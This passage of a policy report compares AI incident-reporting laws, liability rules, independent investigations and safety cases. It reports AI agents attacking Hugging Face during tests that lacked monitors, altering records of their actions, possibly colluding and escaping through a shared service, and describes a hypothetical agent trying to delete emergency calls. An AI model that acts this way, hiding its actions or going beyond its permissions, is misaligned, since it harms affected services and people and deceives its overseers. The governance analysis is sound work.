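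| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | Provider of the system | In practice, December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents, defined as above | Without undue delay | Developer of the model | August 2025 |
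| California SB 53 | The four kinds of critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Frontier developer | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | The same four kinds | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Frontier developer | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Critical safety incidents, on California's model | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Frontier developer | January 2027 |

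California's 15-day period starts when a developer discovers the incident. New York's 72 hours can start earlier, once the developer has learned enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident occurred. This could matter at a company like OpenAI, where different teams knew parts of what its agents were doing before the agents attacked Hugging Face. A court would still have to decide whether a company has "learned" something that no single employee pieced together.

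California's definition may not cover even that attack. There are no known deaths or injuries and no reports of damage near $1 billion, so the attack would probably have to qualify as deception of the developer. Some agents did alter records of what they had done, but lawyers could argue over whether this showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, and whether a hacking test is designed to elicit deception.

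### Duties that apply before an event

California requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework and follow it. The company must explain in the framework how it assesses catastrophic risks, uses outside assessors, governs itself and deals with models that circumvent oversight during internal use. It must also send summaries of its assessments of internal risks to the state, normally every three months. These rules cover the organisation as well as the model, as advocates of the structural framing recommend.

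However, each company decides what its framework promises. California can fine a company up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, so a vague framework lowers the risk of a fine. New York's wording is slightly stricter because it requires a detailed description of how a company "handles" each subject, while California's requires a description of how the company "approaches" it. Illinois goes further and is the first state to require independent audits. The lawyer Jonathan Tam writes in *United States* that these begin in 2028.

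In Europe, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate the models, protect them against theft, and assess and reduce systemic risks. A systemic risk is roughly a large-scale danger to health, safety, rights or society that arises from a model's advanced capabilities. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* confirms that duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025.

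The EU's rules for high-risk systems come closer to addressing authority. Providers must manage risks throughout a system's life, keep automatic logs, and design the system so that people can interrupt it. Organisations that use the system must ensure that its human overseers have the necessary competence, training and authority. This rule is meant to prevent jobs like that of the hypothetical insurer's clerk, who may overturn any refusal but cannot see the scanned page.

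These rules are not yet in force. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for systems used in listed fields, and those built into regulated products have until August 2028. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to technical standards and national authorities' preparations running late, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The AI Act's section on incident reports was not postponed, but it applies to high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems were postponed.

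An EU design rule that took effect on 2 December 2026 prohibits companies from selling AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers systems made for this purpose, as well as systems that lack adequate safeguards when such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome". A company therefore cannot defend itself by pointing to its lack of intent or to user misuse that it could have expected.

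Congress could still change the American rules. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that no federal statute overrides state AI laws, but that a leading bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from imposing new requirements on developers for risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. One of its sponsors proposed in November to let stricter state laws stand.

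### A near miss at an ambulance service

Suppose an ambulance service uses an AI agent, built on a frontier model, to rank emergency calls by urgency. The agent only needs to read calls and assign priorities, but its supplier has also left it able to delete calls. One night it mistakes 60 open calls for duplicates and sends a command to delete them. The command fails because a backup has locked the database. Ambulances reach everyone, and an engineer finds the failed command in a log the next morning.

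| Rules | Must anyone report the near miss? | Must anyone have checked the permission beforehand? |
|---|---|---|
| California, New York, Illinois | No, because nobody came to harm and the agent did not deceive its developer | No, unless a frontier developer had identified it as part of a catastrophic risk |
| EU reports of serious incidents | No, because the definition requires harm | No |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | No | Probably not, since the developer assesses the model and the supplier sets the permissions |
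| EU duties for high-risk systems, from December 2027 | Yes, if it shows a danger to health or safety | Yes, as part of managing risks |

The last row depends on a separate part of the AI Act. An organisation that has reason to think a high-risk system endangers people must stop using it and inform the supplier and the authorities. The supplier must then investigate the causes. A hazard is enough to trigger this duty, so the failed command could trigger it. Systems that rank emergency calls are on the EU's high-risk list, but in December 2026 none of these laws would yet require anyone to report the command.

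If the backup had not been running and a caller had died, the EU's high-risk rules would give the supplier ten days to report the death. In California, the model's developer would have to report it only if it resulted from a loss of control. The developer could argue that nobody had lost control, because the agent used a permission its supplier had given it. The system is equally dangerous whether or not the caller dies, and the difference is luck, as it was between the American gas releases and Bhopal.

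Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, note that mature high-risk industries routinely collect data on near misses, while AI has no widely adopted equivalent. Companies also cannot rely on software to find every problem. In a study of generative AI cloud services cited in the paper, people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of incidents.

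### How far a report must look for causes

California and New York ask for four facts in a report: the date, why the event qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. They do not ask for a cause. The report can alert the authorities quickly, but somebody else has to find out why the event happened.

The EU requires providers of high-risk systems to investigate serious incidents and the system involved. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the European Commission's reporting form includes the question "What went wrong with the system?" and another about the likely cause, while firm conclusions about root causes belong in a final report. The first question suits the accident framing. A Dutch official could have truthfully answered that nothing had gone wrong with the risk model, because it had found a family that had made a mistake.

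The OECD's proposed form separates direct causes from contributing factors and includes questions about overreliance and human error. A company therefore has more room to describe failures outside the model, but also more to fill in before it knows the answers. Sidhu and colleagues leave open how much an initial report should cover, but they recommend that companies preserve records of safeguards, approvals and how staff pass on warnings, because an investigator cannot reconstruct these from an agent's logs.

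### Bad information and defective systems

A report can also identify a cause and still lead to the wrong reform. Santoro (2026), in *When AI Fails, What Actually Failed?*, argues that people confuse failures caused by bad information with failures caused by defective AI. In February 2026, an American missile hit a girls' school in Minab, Iran, and killed 165 people. A preliminary military investigation blamed a targeting database that had wrongly listed the school as a military site for at least a decade. A human analyst using the same database would have made the same mistake, so better AI would not have prevented the strike.

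Santoro also describes the opposite case, in which the information is correct but the system draws a bad conclusion from it. A targeting system might see fighters use one civilian vehicle and then classify every similar vehicle as a target. Updating a database would not correct this. Santoro warns that confusing the two failures leads investigators to blame the wrong people and governments to fund the wrong repairs. He wants separate accountability for data and for systems, and he wants investigations to examine both before they close.

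That last rule would have helped after the Lion Air crash, where a sensor gave false readings and the software acted on them too easily. An investigator who examined only the sensor would have missed the design flaw that endangered the next aircraft.

The boundary is less clear in another of Santoro's examples, a sepsis-prediction model made by Epic Systems that missed about two-thirds of cases at Michigan Medicine. Santoro attributes this to incomplete and inconsistent patient records. But hospital records are often incomplete, so one could equally say that the model was unsuitable for hospitals. The choice between these explanations determines whether the burden falls on the hospital or the developer.

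Two tracks would also miss the worst part of the Dutch scandal, the all-or-nothing repayments, which came from what officials did with a correct result. A third track for the consequences attached to a system's output would cover these repayments. Santoro's distinction does not replace the one between accident and structural framings. A wrong label in a database may be a clerk's slip, but if it stays there for ten years, nobody was effectively checking.

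### Negligence and defective design

In a negligence claim, a court asks whether someone took less care than a reasonable person would have. American judges sometimes use a test that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. Suppose removing the ambulance agent's permission to delete calls would cost €2,000, and leaving it creates a one in 1,000 chance of a €5 million loss. The expected loss is

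0.001 × €5,000,000 = €5,000

so the supplier should have removed it. After the near miss, the supplier has reason to think the probability is much higher, which makes inaction harder to defend. Unfortunately, this also gives companies a reason to avoid writing near misses down.

A negligence case resembles the accident framing when the court looks only at the person nearest the harm, such as a distracted safety driver. But a court can also find a company negligent in how it organised the work.

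Product liability law instead concerns the product. American law distinguishes a manufacturing defect, where an item departs from its intended design, from a design defect, where the design itself is unreasonably dangerous and a safer one was available. A manufacturing defect corresponds closely to a component failure, while a design defect fits the structural framing, since every copy of the product carries the same danger even if it works as designed.

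The EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, covers products, including software and AI, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how the product may learn after its sale and how it may interact with other products that people can be expected to use with it. The Mars Polar Lander would do badly on that test because its legs and software each worked but failed in combination.

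The directive also addresses how hard it is to prove what happened inside a complex system. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if it refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, they can presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, once the claimant shows that this is likely. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This defence preserves the accident framing only for harm that was unforeseeable.

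New York's law gives people harmed by AI no new right to sue, and developers can still argue that another person or factor was responsible. But under the EU directive, a third party's contribution to the harm does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim. If a caller had died in the ambulance example, her family could sue the agent's supplier even if a dispatcher had also made a mistake.

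The directive still imposes liability for a product's design only after the product has caused damage, so nobody could bring a claim over the near miss. It also covers only certain losses by individuals, such as death, injury, damage to property they do not use solely for work, and loss of data they do not use for work at all. PocketOS could not use it to recover the cost of its lost bookings, nor could the Dutch parents use it to challenge repayment demands.

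### Who should investigate

A lawsuit may take years and can end in a settlement before anyone establishes what went wrong. Some researchers therefore want an AI equivalent of the NTSB, the US transport safety board. The NTSB can compel evidence, but it cannot fine anyone or write regulations. Companies involved in a crash contribute technical staff, while the board decides what to investigate and writes the conclusions. Federal law keeps the board's reports out of damages suits, which makes it somewhat safer for companies to cooperate.

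A board with these powers could have set its own terms after the Hugging Face attack, instead of negotiating them with OpenAI. It could have started its inquiry in April, when an agent left the first stray file, and asked managers why the tests lacked monitors. But the NTSB has investigated transport for decades, while a new AI board would need people who understand frontier models, and many of them work for the companies it would investigate.

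METR has proposed independent root-cause investigations of the most serious agent incidents. According to The Decoder, investigators would establish which safeguards were active, whether agents colluded, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The investigators would then try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's planned fixes address the cause. They would need to run the models, search the training data and interview staff.

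Under the proposal, investigators could test a repair on the model itself. This would show more thoroughly than most crash reports do whether a better part would prevent the harm. The proposal includes less about who had the authority to stop the agents, although staff interviews could reveal that.

Finding the cause will often be difficult. METR suggests ablation tests, in which researchers remove some of the training data and see whether the behaviour changes. Retraining a frontier model from scratch would be extremely expensive, so researchers would probably use smaller models or repeat only the last part of training, and the result might not hold for the original model. Even if the behaviour disappeared, the removed data might have mattered only in combination with impossible tasks or missing monitors.

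### Cost and secrecy

METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. In the Hugging Face attack alone, investigators faced about 17,600 automated actions, according to The Decoder. A company could not investigate every odd event this thoroughly.

An authority would need far fewer staff to handle near misses if it collected a brief form for each one and fully investigated only a few. Suppose it receives 50 reports of serious incidents a year and near misses are 100 times as common. Collecting near misses would add 5,000 reports. At one hour per report, reviewing them would take about three full-time employees. At ten hours per report, it would take about 31. The authority would still have to choose carefully which near misses to investigate, and Sidhu and colleagues warn that harms that look trivial individually can be severe in total.

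Companies also have good reasons to keep some details private. Attackers could use a published report to exploit a flaw that other companies have not yet fixed. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, and from 2027 the state will publish only anonymous, combined information each year. New York will do the same from 2028. In Illinois, companies must publish redacted versions of their audits, according to the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen advances critical AI safety measure to address catastrophic risks, increasing transparency*.

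An engineer cannot learn from annual totals whether another company's agent escaped through the same kind of shared service. Airlines, by contrast, can read full reports on their competitors' crashes. Regulators could come closer to this by sharing technical findings with other developers first and publishing them once everyone has had time to make repairs.

### Safety cases and empty compliance

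In September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to present a safety case before frontier training continues. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular purpose. British regulators have required them on offshore oil platforms since the early 1990s, after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people.

A safety case for the ambulance agent might include the claim that the agent cannot delete an open call. The argument would be that no credential the agent can reach allows deletion, and that it cannot get the same result by overwriting a record. The evidence would include a complete list of credentials and the results of attempts to make the agent delete or overwrite test calls. An assessor could reject the case if the list omitted one credential, even if the agent had never deleted anything.

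A safety case, like OpenAI's new rules for serious alerts, requires the people who want to continue to justify doing so. This is much harder to do for frontier training, because developers cannot list everything a new model might learn to do. They would have to rely more on safeguards around the model, such as independent controls on internet access and the ability to stop a training run quickly.

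A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006, a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had completed a safety case for the fleet the year before. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". He found that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. This resembles the normalization of deviance that Vaughan found at NASA.

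Haddon-Cave thought a competent safety case would have found the fire hazard and prevented the disaster. That required people who were seriously trying to find out whether the aircraft was dangerous. An AI developer that writes its own safety case, chooses the assessor and loses money for every week of delay has good reason not to try very hard. A regulator could weaken that incentive by choosing the assessor, paying for the work from a levy on all developers, and refusing permission to continue until the assessor's objections have been answered.
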